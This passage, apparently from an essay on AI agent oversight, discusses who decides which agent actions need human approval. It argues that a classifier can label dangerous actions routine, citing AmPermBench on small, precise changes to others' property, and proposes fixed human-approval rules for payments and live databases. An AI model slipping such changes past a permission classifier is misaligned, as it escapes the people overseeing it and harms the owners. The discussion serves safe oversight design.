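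The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since *Loop Engineering* also keeps people in charge of releases. It matters more who decides which actions count as high-stakes. If the classifier sorts the actions, people will never see the dangerous ones it labels routine, and AmPermBench suggests that these include small, precise changes to things that belong to somebody else. A fixed rule is safer. The online shop could require a person's approval for anything that touches customer payments or the live database, however the agent or the classifier labels it.
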